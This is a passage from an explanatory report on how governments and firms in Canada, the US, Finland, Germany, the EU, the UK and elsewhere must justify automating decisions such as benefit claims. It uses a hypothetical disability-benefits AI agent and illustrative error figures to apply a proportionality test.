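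Other answers in the same assessment did add to the score. The department received three points because the project was under intense public scrutiny, three because its clients were vulnerable, and four because the system would make assessments that required judgment. In the current version, the reasons for automating account for only a small share of the project part, which also covers the risk profile and legal authority and can contribute at most 22 of 169 points.

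No answer can stop a project. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat uses the total score to assign an impact level, which determines the safeguards the department must adopt. A poor reason for automating might at most push a system into a higher level with more safeguards, and even an excellent reason does not lower the score. This is defensible for a risk score, because needing a system doesn't make it safer, but it means that nobody weighs the need against the risk in the calculation.

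A department must also state whether the project needs new policy or legal authority, and the pay assistant received two points because it did. In the Robodebt case, officials who believed that averaging incomes needed no new law would have answered no. The 2025 version makes departments explain this answer too, and a published explanation might have exposed the mistake. Departments must also consult their lawyers from the concept stage, before they develop or buy anything.

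Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when they publish the final results. By the start of design, a team is already in place to build the system. Its members can describe the project well, but they are also the people least likely to decide against building it.

### How 90 points become Level II

The AIA produces two totals. The raw impact score adds up the risks, to a maximum of 169. Questions about data account for up to 55 points and questions about the decision's impact for up to 52. The mitigation score adds up the department's precautions, to a maximum of 77. The raw score, as a percentage of 169, gives the impact level:

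| Level | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|
| I | 0–25% |
| II | 26–50% |
| III | 51–75% |
| IV | 76–100% |

If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, the department takes 15% off the raw score before working out the level. Suppose the disability agent has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of 169 and puts it at Level III. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so the agency needs 62 mitigation points to get the deduction, and with 61 the agent stays at Level III. With 62, the raw score falls by 13.5 to 76.5, which is 45% of 169, and the agent drops to Level II.

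By the same arithmetic, the discount can move a raw score of 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II. It can move a score of 129 to 149 from Level IV to Level III, where a deputy head approves the system and ministers do not have to. The discount cut the pay assistant's score from 54 to 46. A tool that helps prioritise Employment Insurance claims did not receive it. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for that tool lists a score of 30 both before and after mitigation, though the tool was already at Level I, the lowest level.

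The discount rewards departments for taking precautions early, and a well-protected system may need less supervision. But the calculation adds up points for precautions without matching them to the system's risks. Consultation is worth 10 of the 77 points, so a department could score nothing for it and still qualify with 62 of the other 67. The agency might earn most of its points for privacy measures and audit trails even if the main danger is that the agent misreads medical evidence.

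These figures apply only to the current version. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) describes how officials have kept revising the criteria and the scoring. An earlier version described by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions and 34 on mitigation, compared with 65 and 41 now. A score of 54 may therefore not mean the same thing in different years.

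### What the lower level removes

Moving from Level III to Level II mainly affects who decides. Under the directive's 2023 text, published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a Level II system may decide without direct human involvement. The agency would no longer need the specific points of human intervention or the final human decision that Level III requires. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed keeping this division between the levels, but would have people check the system's quality and be able to override it at the lower levels. Under either text, the 13.5-point discount would let the disability agent refuse a claim before any caseworker had read the file.

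Under the 2023 text, the deputy head also no longer has to approve the system, and staff need documentation about it but not training courses. The agency no longer needs a plan for keeping the service running if the system becomes unavailable, a serious omission for an agency that has let most of its caseworkers go. The 2024 proposal would restore some control by having an assistant deputy minister, the senior official responsible for the programme, approve systems at Levels I and II.

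For the pay assistant, the department promised more human involvement than the rule required. Public Services and Procurement Canada wrote that its staff would make every decision, but its assessment came out at Level II, and the requirements the questionnaire generated allowed decisions without direct human involvement. If the department later wanted to remove its staff from the process, it would have to update the assessment, but the Level II rating alone would not rule out the change.

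Veterans Affairs Canada, which pays disability benefits to veterans, has made a more careful choice. Its Claim Summary Tool extracts the main details from an applicant's medical and service records. If the summary is enough to support approval, staff can approve the claim without reading every document. Otherwise, someone must read the whole file before deciding. An omission from the summary can therefore delay a benefit but should not, by itself, cause a refusal.

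Veterans Affairs Canada published an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) for its summary tool even though people make all the final decisions. Before introducing the tool, staff compared decisions made with and without the summaries and judged the results reliable. A justification needs this kind of evidence, though the department's explanation to veterans gives no error rates. The design also distinguishes approvals from refusals, which the Canadian impact levels do not. An agency could let software speed up approvals while keeping people in charge of refusals, where a mistake harms the claimant more.

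### When the department doesn't know

The secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a precaution it cannot confirm, but it can understate risk. If the benefits agency has never followed up the people it refuses, it may not know whether the harm lasts weeks or years. Under the instruction, it would choose "brief", the answer that adds least to the raw score.

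Several such answers could move a system down a level. An agency that had studied its claimants and found lasting harm would then face stricter rules than one that had never looked. The second assessment, just before launch, gives the agency a chance to replace its guesses, and the secretariat can ask for documentary evidence. Some questions in the 2025 version also allow "Unsure" or "Unknown" as an answer but require an explanation. A simple improvement would be to give every unknown risk the highest available score until the agency determined the actual risk.

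### The American memoranda

OMB's 2025 memorandum M-25-21, which replaced 2024's M-24-10, requires agencies to complete an impact assessment before deploying high-impact AI. The agency must state the system's purpose and expected benefit, and support the benefit with metrics or a qualitative analysis. It must also cover the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and when it will reassess the system. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment.

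This goes further than Canada's questionnaire by requiring an official to sign to accept the risk of a particular system. But it is weaker on alternatives, because the comparison with the existing process need not include a third option, such as improving that process.

Agencies had until April 2026 to make existing high-impact AI follow the minimum practices or stop using it. The rule is stricter about missing paperwork than about poor reasoning. The benefits agency would have to switch off its agent if it never wrote an assessment, but it would probably have complied if it wrote a weak one and an official accepted the risk.

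Agencies can also get a waiver from their own chief AI officer, who must find in writing that following a required safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. This test is clearer than the one the memorandum sets for using the AI at all. The officer tracks the waivers and reports them to OMB, and the agency publishes a summary of each with its justification.

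American agencies can run a small pilot without meeting all the minimum practices if they limit its scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies and tracks it, and people can opt in where possible. Canada's directive applies in full to a pilot that affects real clients. The American approach makes it easier to collect the evidence that a good justification needs, like that from the child protection trial, but there is a danger that an agency will keep extending its pilot.

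The 2024 memorandum required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, to let them opt for a human alternative. The 2025 memorandum dropped both requirements. It kept access to human review and appeal where appropriate, but a disability claimant who does not know that an AI agent assessed her file has less information on which to base an appeal.

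### A formal decision in Finland

In Finland, an authority must adopt a written decision to automate before it starts to decide cases automatically. The document describes the process, its legal basis and who is responsible for it, and the authority publishes it. This requirement comes from amendments to the Administrative Procedure Act and the law on public information management, which took effect on 1 May 2023. Parliament passed them in response to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who supervises the legality of public administration and had criticised the tax authority in 2019 for automating decisions without a sufficient basis in law.

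The law also limits what an authority can automate. Software may decide a case alone only if the case needs no individual consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the part that does. People must write the rules that the software applies, so an authority cannot use rules that a machine-learning system has derived from past cases. The recipient of a decision must be able to ask an official to reconsider it free of charge, unless the authority has granted everything she asked for.

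For the benefits agency, these limits would matter more than any questionnaire. An official would have to judge whether the medical evidence met the definition of disability, and software could then calculate the benefit and start the payment. The agency would not have to prove that it needed automation, because the Finnish test is whether automation is lawful. A system could therefore pass even if it served no purpose, and an AI agent that weighed medical evidence would fail however well it did so.

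Whether a fixed limit is wise depends on how well officials decide such cases. It protects people from a persuasive but mistaken business case, but it also prevents an authority from using a system that has proved more accurate and consistent than its staff. Since the limits apply only to decisions made without human involvement, an authority could avoid them by having a caseworker approve each recommendation in ninety seconds.

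### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia asks about alternatives to AI more directly than Canada does. Version 2.0 of its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, which took effect in December 2025, introduced compulsory impact assessments for uses that meet certain criteria, including AI that materially influences administrative decisions. The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, provides the form. Before rating the risks, an agency describes the problem, explains how AI would address it, outlines alternatives that do not use AI and sets out the expected benefits.

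Defining the problem first is sensible, because the team may notice that it does not need AI. If the agency rates every risk as low, it can stop there. Otherwise it completes a fuller assessment, including fairness, reliability and people's ability to contest decisions. High-risk uses also need oversight by a board or senior executive and a review at least once a year. An official in the agency approves the assessment, but the agency does not have to publish it. Agencies publish only a general statement about how they use AI, so a claimants' group might never see why an agency chose an AI agent over more caseworkers.

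The United Kingdom relies on publication under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which dates from 2021. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, then for some of the public bodies attached to them. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. A department writes a short summary for general readers and a longer record for specialists. The longer record includes the tool's benefits, the process it replaced, the alternatives the department considered, the data, the risks and people's role in decisions.

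The record names a senior owner, but the standard does not give that person a test to apply. Departments can also use the tool without publishing the record. A department that wrote only "modernise service delivery" under benefits would risk little beyond embarrassment if someone read the record. Still, the British record describes the old process, which outsiders need to know to judge whether the new one is an improvement.

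| Rule | Must the body say why? | Must it address alternatives? | Who signs? | Is it public? | What follows from a weak answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Canada: AIA** | Yes, in twelve questions | Yes or no, with an explanation only after a yes | A senior official is responsible; the deputy head approves at Level III and ministers at Level IV | Yes | Possible criticism, and at most a higher impact level |
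| **US: M-24-10 (replaced)** | Yes, with evidence of benefit | Yes, if the agency could not quantify the benefit | The agency, after an independent review | Only in an inventory of uses | The agency was not to use AI whose benefits failed to outweigh its risks |
| **US: M-25-21** | Yes, with metrics or qualitative analysis | Only the existing process | An official who accepts the risk | Only in an inventory of uses and summaries of waivers | Probably nothing if the official accepts the risk; a missing assessment means stopping |
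| **Finland: 2023 law** | It must show a legal basis, but not a need | No | The authority, by formal decision | Yes | Automation outside the legal limits is unlawful, however good the reasons |
| **Australia: impact assessment** | Yes, starting with the problem | Yes, those without AI | An approving official in the agency | No | The official can withhold approval |
| **UK: transparency standard** | Yes, as a description of benefits | Yes, those it considered | A named senior owner, with no formal test | Yes | Possible criticism |

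Whether each rule would have covered Robodebt also depends on what counts as automation. The American and Australian rules cover AI, so they would probably not have applied to Robodebt's income averaging, which was simple arithmetic. Canada's directive extends beyond AI but excludes software that only automates calculations. The Australian department could have argued that its system qualified for that exclusion, although the system also replaced an official's judgment about whether an average was fair evidence of what someone had earned. Finland's law was written for software that applies fixed rules. It would have required the department to publish the legal basis for averaging, the part of the scheme its officials could not have defended, before sending the first letter.

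## When does the law ask whether automation is proportionate?

Most of the rules for public bodies let an agency automate without comparing the AI system with a serious alternative. The proportionality test, which courts in many countries apply when a government restricts someone's rights, makes this harder. Courts check whether the measure has a legitimate aim, helps achieve it, is necessary to achieve it, and does enough good to justify the burden on those affected. The test formally applies only where a right is at stake, such as privacy or property, and property can include a welfare benefit under the European Convention on Human Rights. A deployer can use the same four steps to decide whether to automate.

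### Three ways to decide 100,000 claims

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that the benefits agency receives 100,000 disability claims a year. Caseworkers wrongly refuse 6,000 claims, and the AI agent would wrongly refuse 4,000. But appeals correct half of the caseworkers' errors and only a fifth of the agent's, perhaps because fewer claimants challenge a computer, or because the officials who hear appeals trust it too much. After appeals, 3,000 people would wrongly go without a benefit if caseworkers decided the claims, and 3,200 if the agent did. The agency could also keep its caseworkers and give them AI that summarises files and chases doctors for missing forms.

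| Illustrative figures for 100,000 claims | Caseworkers alone | Agent alone | Caseworkers assisted by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused at first | 6,000 | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| Corrected on appeal | 3,000 | 800 | 1,800 |
| Still wrong after appeals | 3,000 | 3,200 | 2,700 |
| Average wait | 8 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| Yearly cost | $50 million | $20 million | $42 million |

**Legitimate aim.** The agency must name a purpose that could justify the measure. Shorter waits would qualify. Saving money might too, since the European Convention lists a country's economic well-being among the aims that can justify interfering with private life. "Modernise service delivery" would not qualify, because it describes the measure without giving a reason for it. The evidence for this step is in the agency's records of waiting times, complaints and successful appeals.

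The **suitability** test requires the measure to help achieve its aim, though not necessarily in full. The agent passes if the aim is shorter waits, but not if the aim is to leave fewer eligible people without a benefit, because 200 more of them would go without. The agency should therefore commit to its aim before it sees results, or it could pick whichever aim the agent happened to serve.

**Necessity.** A measure is unnecessary if something less harmful would achieve the aim about as well. On the first two columns of the table alone, the agency can argue that the agent is necessary because it is faster and cheaper and makes fewer errors at first. The third column weakens that argument because assisted caseworkers save two of the three months that the agent saves, leave 500 fewer people wrongly refused, and keep a person responsible for each decision.

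The agency would reply that this option is slower and costs $22 million more. That is relevant because in *Bank Mellat* (2013), a case about restrictions on an Iranian bank, the UK Supreme Court asked whether a less intrusive measure was available that would not unacceptably compromise the objective. Judges therefore have to decide how much delay or expense is unacceptable. Here the extra cost is $44,000 for each lasting wrongful refusal avoided. If the benefit is worth $15,000 a year, a wrongly refused claimant loses more than $44,000 within three years.

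A necessity test can also lead to improvements in a system without ruling it out. If the agency kept the agent but improved the appeals process so that it corrected a quarter of the agent's errors, 3,000 people would remain wrongly refused, the same as under the caseworkers. If appeals corrected half, only 2,000 would remain, fewer than in any column of the table. An agency that wants full automation should have to explain why it did not try improving appeals.

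**Balance.** Even if a court accepts that the alternatives cost too much, it must still ask whether the gains are worth the harm to claimants. Compared with caseworkers alone, the agent produces 2,200 fewer errors that appeals later correct and 200 more that nobody corrects. Considering errors alone, the agent does more harm only if a lasting wrongful refusal is more than eleven times as bad as a temporary one. It could be, because a lasting refusal might mean twenty years without money and a temporary one six months. But a temporary refusal can also do lasting harm, since some people lose their homes within those six months.

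No formula settles this comparison. It also matters who the 3,200 are. If most of them have a mental illness that makes it hard to appeal, the agency would be accepting harm to the people least able to object in exchange for faster decisions for everyone else. The table also omits claimants who receive a benefit they are not entitled to, and a real assessment would have to count them.

### What a trial could establish

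Few agencies have figures like these, and they can't get them from a vendor's accuracy score. In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026), Raji, Liu and colleagues argue that an evaluation should measure a system's effect on decisions and outcomes as well as its accuracy. They give the example of New York City, which publishes a detailed evaluation of its pretrial risk tool but not how judges' release decisions change with the score. Similar tools can have different effects. In a companion paper, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Liu, Raji and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial in which data-driven advice to students raised graduation at Georgia State University by seven percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's warning system for school dropouts suggested little or no effect.

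The benefits agency could start by running the agent alongside its caseworkers without acting on the agent's decisions. A panel of experienced officials would then decide a random sample of the same claims again, without knowing who had decided them before. This would give the agency the 6,000 and 4,000 figures at little risk to claimants. It would not provide the 3,000 and 3,200 figures, because claimants cannot appeal against decisions they never receive.

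To learn about appeals, the agency would have to let the agent decide some real claims. It could assign claims at random to caseworkers, to the agent or to caseworkers assisted by the AI, then follow every refusal for a year, including those that nobody appealed. It should also record how often the assisted caseworkers follow the AI, because a poor result might reflect a bad tool or one that nobody used. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that randomly gave employment caseworkers a tool for choosing jobseekers' programmes, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

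Some of these differences would take far larger trials to detect than others. If the panel can always tell which refusals were wrong, and the agency wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, it would need about 1,900 claims in each group to show that the agent makes fewer errors at first. There would be roughly 76 wrongful refusals in the agent's group and 114 in the other, enough to show that appeals work much less well against the agent. But showing that the agent leaves more people wrongly refused in the end would take about 118,000 claims in each group, because the two rates, 3.2% and 3.0%, are so close. Comparing just these two groups would use more than two years of claims.

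The question that matters most to claimants is whether the agent leaves more people wrongly refused. The burden of proof would therefore decide it, because neither the agency nor its critics could prove their case in any reasonable time. The agency would do better to fix its appeals process and test again. If appeals then corrected half of the agent's errors, about 3,800 claims in each group would be enough to show that the agent left fewer people wrongly refused.

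If staff can't switch between methods from one claim to the next, the agency could introduce the system one office at a time, in random order, and compare offices that have it with those still waiting. This requires more claims because offices differ, but it is much better than comparing the whole agency before and after the change. Liu and colleagues point out that American courts often adopted risk scores during wider criminal justice reforms, which makes it hard to tell how much the scores themselves reduced the number of people in jail.

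A trial can also compare only the options its designers thought to include. Raji and colleagues urge organisations to consider alternatives to improving how they select people, such as adding resources or offering a service to everyone. They cite research in which expanding access did more good than improving predictions. A trial at the benefits agency might include a group whose doctors receive a fee for returning forms on time.

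### Necessary for what?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, includes two of the four steps by name. Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in ways likely to create a high risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Systems* summarises what the assessment must do: describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, and cover the risks and safeguards. If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts processing.

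This duty covers private firms as well as public bodies, and the disability agent would clearly fall under it. But the agency has to show that it needs to process the data, not that it needs to replace its caseworkers. Caseworkers read the same medical files, so a reviewer might conclude that the processing is necessary whoever does it. The result also depends on how the agency words its purpose. Only automation can achieve the purpose "to decide claims automatically", but if the purpose is to decide claims correctly within six months, assisted caseworkers become a relevant alternative.

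Article 22 deals with automation more directly, giving people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally need a law that authorises the decision, since a claimant who must consent or go without money has little real choice.

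The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 broadly in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to lend. A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee pass on a result determined by the score.

For private firms, the word "necessary" in the first exception comes closest to a duty to justify automation. Regulators have read it strictly, so a lender that could reasonably use a less intrusive method should struggle to rely on the exception. In 2025 the European Commission proposed to change this. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would let a firm treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it. The proposal would also turn the article from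 a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions.

The change would make the law clearer for firms that decide thousands of small loans a day, and people would keep their right to human intervention. But a lender could call automation necessary without considering whether its own loan officers could make the decisions, and that comparison is what makes a necessity test useful. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an official opinion on the proposal defended the prohibition in principle.

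The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their own position on the wider package. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations would follow. The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations produce a new law.

### Germany's answer in advance

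German law settles part of this question in advance, because the legislature decides which kinds of decision are suitable for full automation. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue an administrative act (a binding decision in an individual case, such as a permit) by wholly automatic means only if legislation permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of assessment. An agency therefore can't authorise itself to automate these decisions, even if it has a good business case.

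The ban on discretion is narrow because German lawyers distinguish discretion, where an official may choose between lawful outcomes, from applying a vague legal term to the facts. Courts can usually fully review how an official applied such a term, and in those cases the official has no margin of assessment. Deciding whether chronic pain meets a legal definition of disability therefore need not involve discretion in the German sense, even though it takes judgment. The Finnish law excludes cases that need individual consideration, so it would probably bar the disability agent more readily.

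Germany has a separate rule for social benefits, in section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code. An authority may decide a case wholly automatically if there is no reason for an official to deal with it individually. It must also take account of relevant facts that the claimant has supplied and that the automatic procedure would otherwise miss. The rule applies to each case rather than to a system as a whole. Software could handle a routine adjustment to a payment, while a claimant who wrote that her condition had changed would need an official. The rule's weakness is that it depends on a person or software recognizing that her letter is relevant.

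A clear limit like section 35a is easier to apply than a proportionality test and harder to manipulate. An authority can tell whether a statute permits its plan without running a trial with some 236,000 claims. But such a limit has the same gaps as the Finnish law. A pointless system can pass, and an authority can avoid the limit by having an official quickly sign off.

### What the judges faulted in SyRI and *Bridges*

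In 2020 two European courts ruled against public bodies that used algorithms to pick people out for attention. Both rulings relied partly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

The first case concerned System Risk Indication, or SyRI, which the Dutch government used to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. Public bodies pooled data on residents of chosen neighbourhoods, including their work, debts, housing and benefits. Software compared the data with a risk model and flagged people who might deserve investigation. An official examined the results before the ministry issued a risk report on anyone. Human rights groups and other claimants sued the state.

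The District Court of The Hague accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it, but found that the legislation behind SyRI failed the last step, a fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion into private life. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that disclosure would teach people how to avoid detection, so the court could not check how the model worked. The state also did not automatically tell people that SyRI had processed their data. Because the state had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods with known problems, there was a risk of discrimination, and nobody outside the government could check whether it had occurred. The court left open whether a risk report counted as an automated decision under the GDPR.

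The ruling of 5 February 2020 left the SyRI legislation without legal effect. The government stopped using the system and did not appeal. But it continued to pursue data pooling, and in 2024 parliament passed a law on data sharing between public bodies that critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

A stricter review of suitability might have ended SyRI sooner. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2019 that the system had not uncovered any new cases of fraud. If so, it had little benefit to justify intruding on thousands of people. For the disability agency, the ruling suggests that good error rates would not be enough. If the agency refused to reveal the agent's criteria, a court might be unable to tell whether the balance was fair, and that would count against the agency.

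In the second case, Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in Cardiff. Cameras scanned the faces of passers-by, and software compared them with a watchlist. When the software found a match, an officer checked the images before anyone approached the person. The system deleted unmatched facial data almost at once.

On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled against the police on three points. The legal framework left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law". The data protection impact assessment was deficient because it wrongly assumed that the system did not infringe Article 8. The police also breached their equality duty by not doing all they reasonably could to find out whether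 the software was biased by race or sex.

The court faulted the police for failing to investigate whether the software was biased, but did not find that it was. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data for commercial reasons, and the judges held that this did not excuse the police from their own duty. A benefits agency that cannot get enough information to test an agent for bias would therefore be unwise to rely on the vendor's assurance.

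Bridges lost on proportionality. The Court of Appeal agreed with the lower court that the benefits were potentially great and the effect on him slight. He argued that the lower court should also have counted the effect on everyone else whose face the cameras had scanned. The Court of Appeal replied that weighing benefits against effects calls for judgment rather than arithmetic, and that a slight effect does not become weightier because many people experience it.

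This reasoning suits a brief scan better than a wrongful refusal of benefits, which is serious even for one person. But it is still an obstacle for anyone who wants courts to consider scale. Each claimant could show the court how the refusal of her claim had harmed her, but the additional 200 lasting errors are visible only across all 100,000 claims. A written justification made before deployment is a better place for that calculation than one person's lawsuit.

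South Wales Police did not appeal. The force revised its policies, and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software's accuracy across demographic groups. By 2023 the police were using live facial recognition in Cardiff again. They could fix the faults with clearer rules and better evidence, whereas SyRI had lost its legal basis. Neither court based its ruling on whether human staff could have done the job acceptably without the software.

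### The missing question in the EU's AI Act

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require some deployers to assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance. It applies to most uses that the Act classifies as high-risk, including decisions about eligibility for public benefits.

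The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the deployer to describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, who is likely to be affected, and the specific risks of harm to them. The deployer must also describe how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It sends the results to a national market surveillance authority.

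The list does not require the deployer to explain why it is using AI, and it does not mention benefits, alternatives or the performance of the people who do the work now. The deployer describes its process in line with the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider designed it for, not the deployer's reasons for wanting it. The benefits agency could complete the assessment accurately and in full without deciding whether the agent was better than its caseworkers. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, part of the Act's introductory text, confirms that the aim is to identify risks and the measures to take if they occur.

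Russo Botero and Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, criticise the assessment because deployers carry it out themselves and it could become a box-ticking exercise. They want affected groups and independent experts to take part, which the recital makes optional. They also want it to remain possible to halt or refuse a deployment if the deployer cannot show that the infringement of rights is proportionate. That would add the final step of the test, but it would work well only if the deployer also had to describe the alternatives.

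The assessment was due to become compulsory on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it a few days before that date. According to the law firm Cooley, the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) delays the relevant part of the Act until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, because standards and national authorities were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments also clarify a grace period for existing systems. The Commission's AI Office must still provide a template for the assessment. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint that suggests its own process, pointed out before the original deadline that no template existed.

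The amendments did not change the list of contents, but they made it easier to reuse a data protection impact assessment by letting deployers refer to its relevant parts or copy them in. An agency that had compared its options under the GDPR could include that comparison in its Article 27 assessment. The amended article does not require it to, however, and the GDPR's necessity test has the limits already described.

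Before the Act became law, the European Law Institute, an independent non-profit that works on European legal reform, had offered legislators a fuller model. Its *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) are a draft law for public authorities. An authority would have to assess whether a system was necessary and proportionate, and whether there were "reasonable alternatives". It would also have to explain in a questionnaire how the system would do the job better than the present arrangement, for example by being faster, cheaper or more accurate.

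The model rules also address evidence. The authority's own staff would run the final tests, on its own equipment and in conditions close to real use. For a high-risk system, an independent expert board would audit the report and could test the system itself. The public would then have at least 30 days to comment. The authority would publish a reasoned final opinion and review the system after six months, then every two years. In an emergency, it could start using the system first and assess it immediately afterwards.

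Even so, the European Law Institute says that its procedure is "not a licensing procedure". A supervisory authority could go to court or issue an order to stop a system that had not been properly assessed, but it could not stop one merely because it disagreed with a proper assessment's conclusion. The agency would make the final choice. The benefits agency might publicly admit that assisted caseworkers would leave fewer people wrongly refused, then choose the AI agent because it was $22 million cheaper. Claimants could at least see what the agency had given up to save that money, and a court hearing a human rights claim would have the comparison.

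### Private firms in North America

A lender or employer doesn't have to show that its aims serve the public, and in much of North America it can automate without giving anyone its reasons. California has gone furthest towards requiring businesses to give reasons. Since 1 January 2026, regulations from the state's privacy agency have required larger businesses to complete a risk assessment before they start using automated decision-making technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. Businesses that were already using it for such decisions on that date have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

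The business must state its purpose and the benefits in specific terms, so a bank could not just write that the system would improve its services. It must weigh these benefits against the risks to consumers' privacy and record its safeguards. The regulations' stated goal is to restrict or prohibit the processing if the risks outweigh the benefits to the consumer, the business, other stakeholders and the public. An earlier draft would have banned processing in that case. In the final version, the business weighs the risks and benefits itself, though regulators can demand to see the assessment.

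This resembles the last step of the proportionality test without the third step. A bank can compare its system's benefits with its risks without considering whether loan officers assisted by AI would achieve nearly the same benefits at less risk. It can also count its own savings as a benefit. This part of the rules applies only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It doesn't cover a firm if a person who understands the output reviews it along with other information and has authority to change the decision. Virginia's 2021 privacy law had already adopted a similar weighing of benefits and risks. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that firms there keep the assessments confidential unless the state's attorney general asks for them in an investigation.

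Colorado has moved in the other direction. Its 2024 AI law would have required deployers of high-risk systems to write impact assessments stating each system's purpose and benefits and analysing its risk of discrimination. Legislators first postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law requires deployers to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones and give people a route to human review, but it does not require them to write down why they use the system.

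Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, which dates from 2000, allows them to use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. The courts and the privacy commissioner consider whether the business has a legitimate need, whether using the information would meet it, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefit. They also consider whether the business could achieve the same ends by less invasive means at comparable cost and with comparable benefits.

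Those questions closely match the four steps, and they have applied to private firms for years. But as in the GDPR, they concern the use of information, not the replacement of a person. The words "comparable cost" also help a firm that automates mainly because staff are expensive. In the illustrative example, assisted caseworkers cost more than twice as much as the agent, so a firm in that position could argue that they were not an alternative of comparable cost.

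Bill C-27, an earlier attempt to replace this law, would have given people a right to an explanation of significant automated decisions, but it lapsed when the prime minister prorogued Parliament in January 2025. The government introduced a new privacy reform bill in 2026. Until a new law takes effect, a Canadian firm that wants to automate its decisions has to satisfy the "reasonable person" test.

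## How do safety-critical fields justify removing human judgment?

A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor or an offshore oil platform must first get somebody outside the company to accept its case for doing so. A bank or a benefits agency can usually start using an AI system without this step, even if its reasons are weak. Nuclear and offshore oil regulators have read such cases for decades, and we can learn as much from some of the failures as from the successes. More recently, governments have demanded evidence of safety for weapons, cars and a medical AI system that make decisions people used to make.

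### More good than harm

The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, puts justification first among its principles. Under this principle, any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm. Engineers work out how to keep the doses low only after a decision meets that test.

Under the justification principle, a use of radiation must be justified before anyone works on making it safer. From the 1920s, shoe shops used X-ray machines to check the fit of children's shoes. Shielding would have made the machines safer, but the principle would have required shops to explain first why an X-ray was better than having an assistant press the toe of the shoe with a thumb.

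Under British law, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004*, nobody may carry out a new class or type of practice until the Justifying Authority, usually a government minister, has found it justified. A practice is justified if its economic, social or other benefits warrant the harm to health it may cause. In the version that applied in early 2018, a class was new if nobody had carried it out in the United Kingdom before 13 May 2000 and no earlier decision had found it justified.

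The minister rules on a whole class of practice, so each company does not have to justify it again. In 2010 the government ruled that two reactor designs, the EPR and the AP1000, were justified, and in 2015 it ruled the same for a third, the ABWR. The developers still had to satisfy the nuclear safety and environmental regulators.

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's public *Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation application register* (2013) lists applications and decisions. Its best-known decisions are approvals. This may be because ministers approve whatever reaches them, or because companies do not spend money on applications they expect to lose. Some uses never reach a minister because the European rules behind the British system banned adding radioactive material to toys, food, cosmetics and jewellery.

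The principle is also less demanding than it sounds. The international commission requires a positive net benefit but does not expect radiation authorities to search for the best alternative, so a reactor can be justified even if wind farms would do more good. Medicine is stricter. In Britain, a qualified practitioner has to consider before each X-ray or scan whether a technique with less radiation, or none, would serve the same purpose for that patient.

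A government could divide the work the same way for AI. It could decide once, for all agencies, that software may request missing medical forms, and leave each agency to make its own case for letting an AI agent stop payments.

### A safety case for one decision

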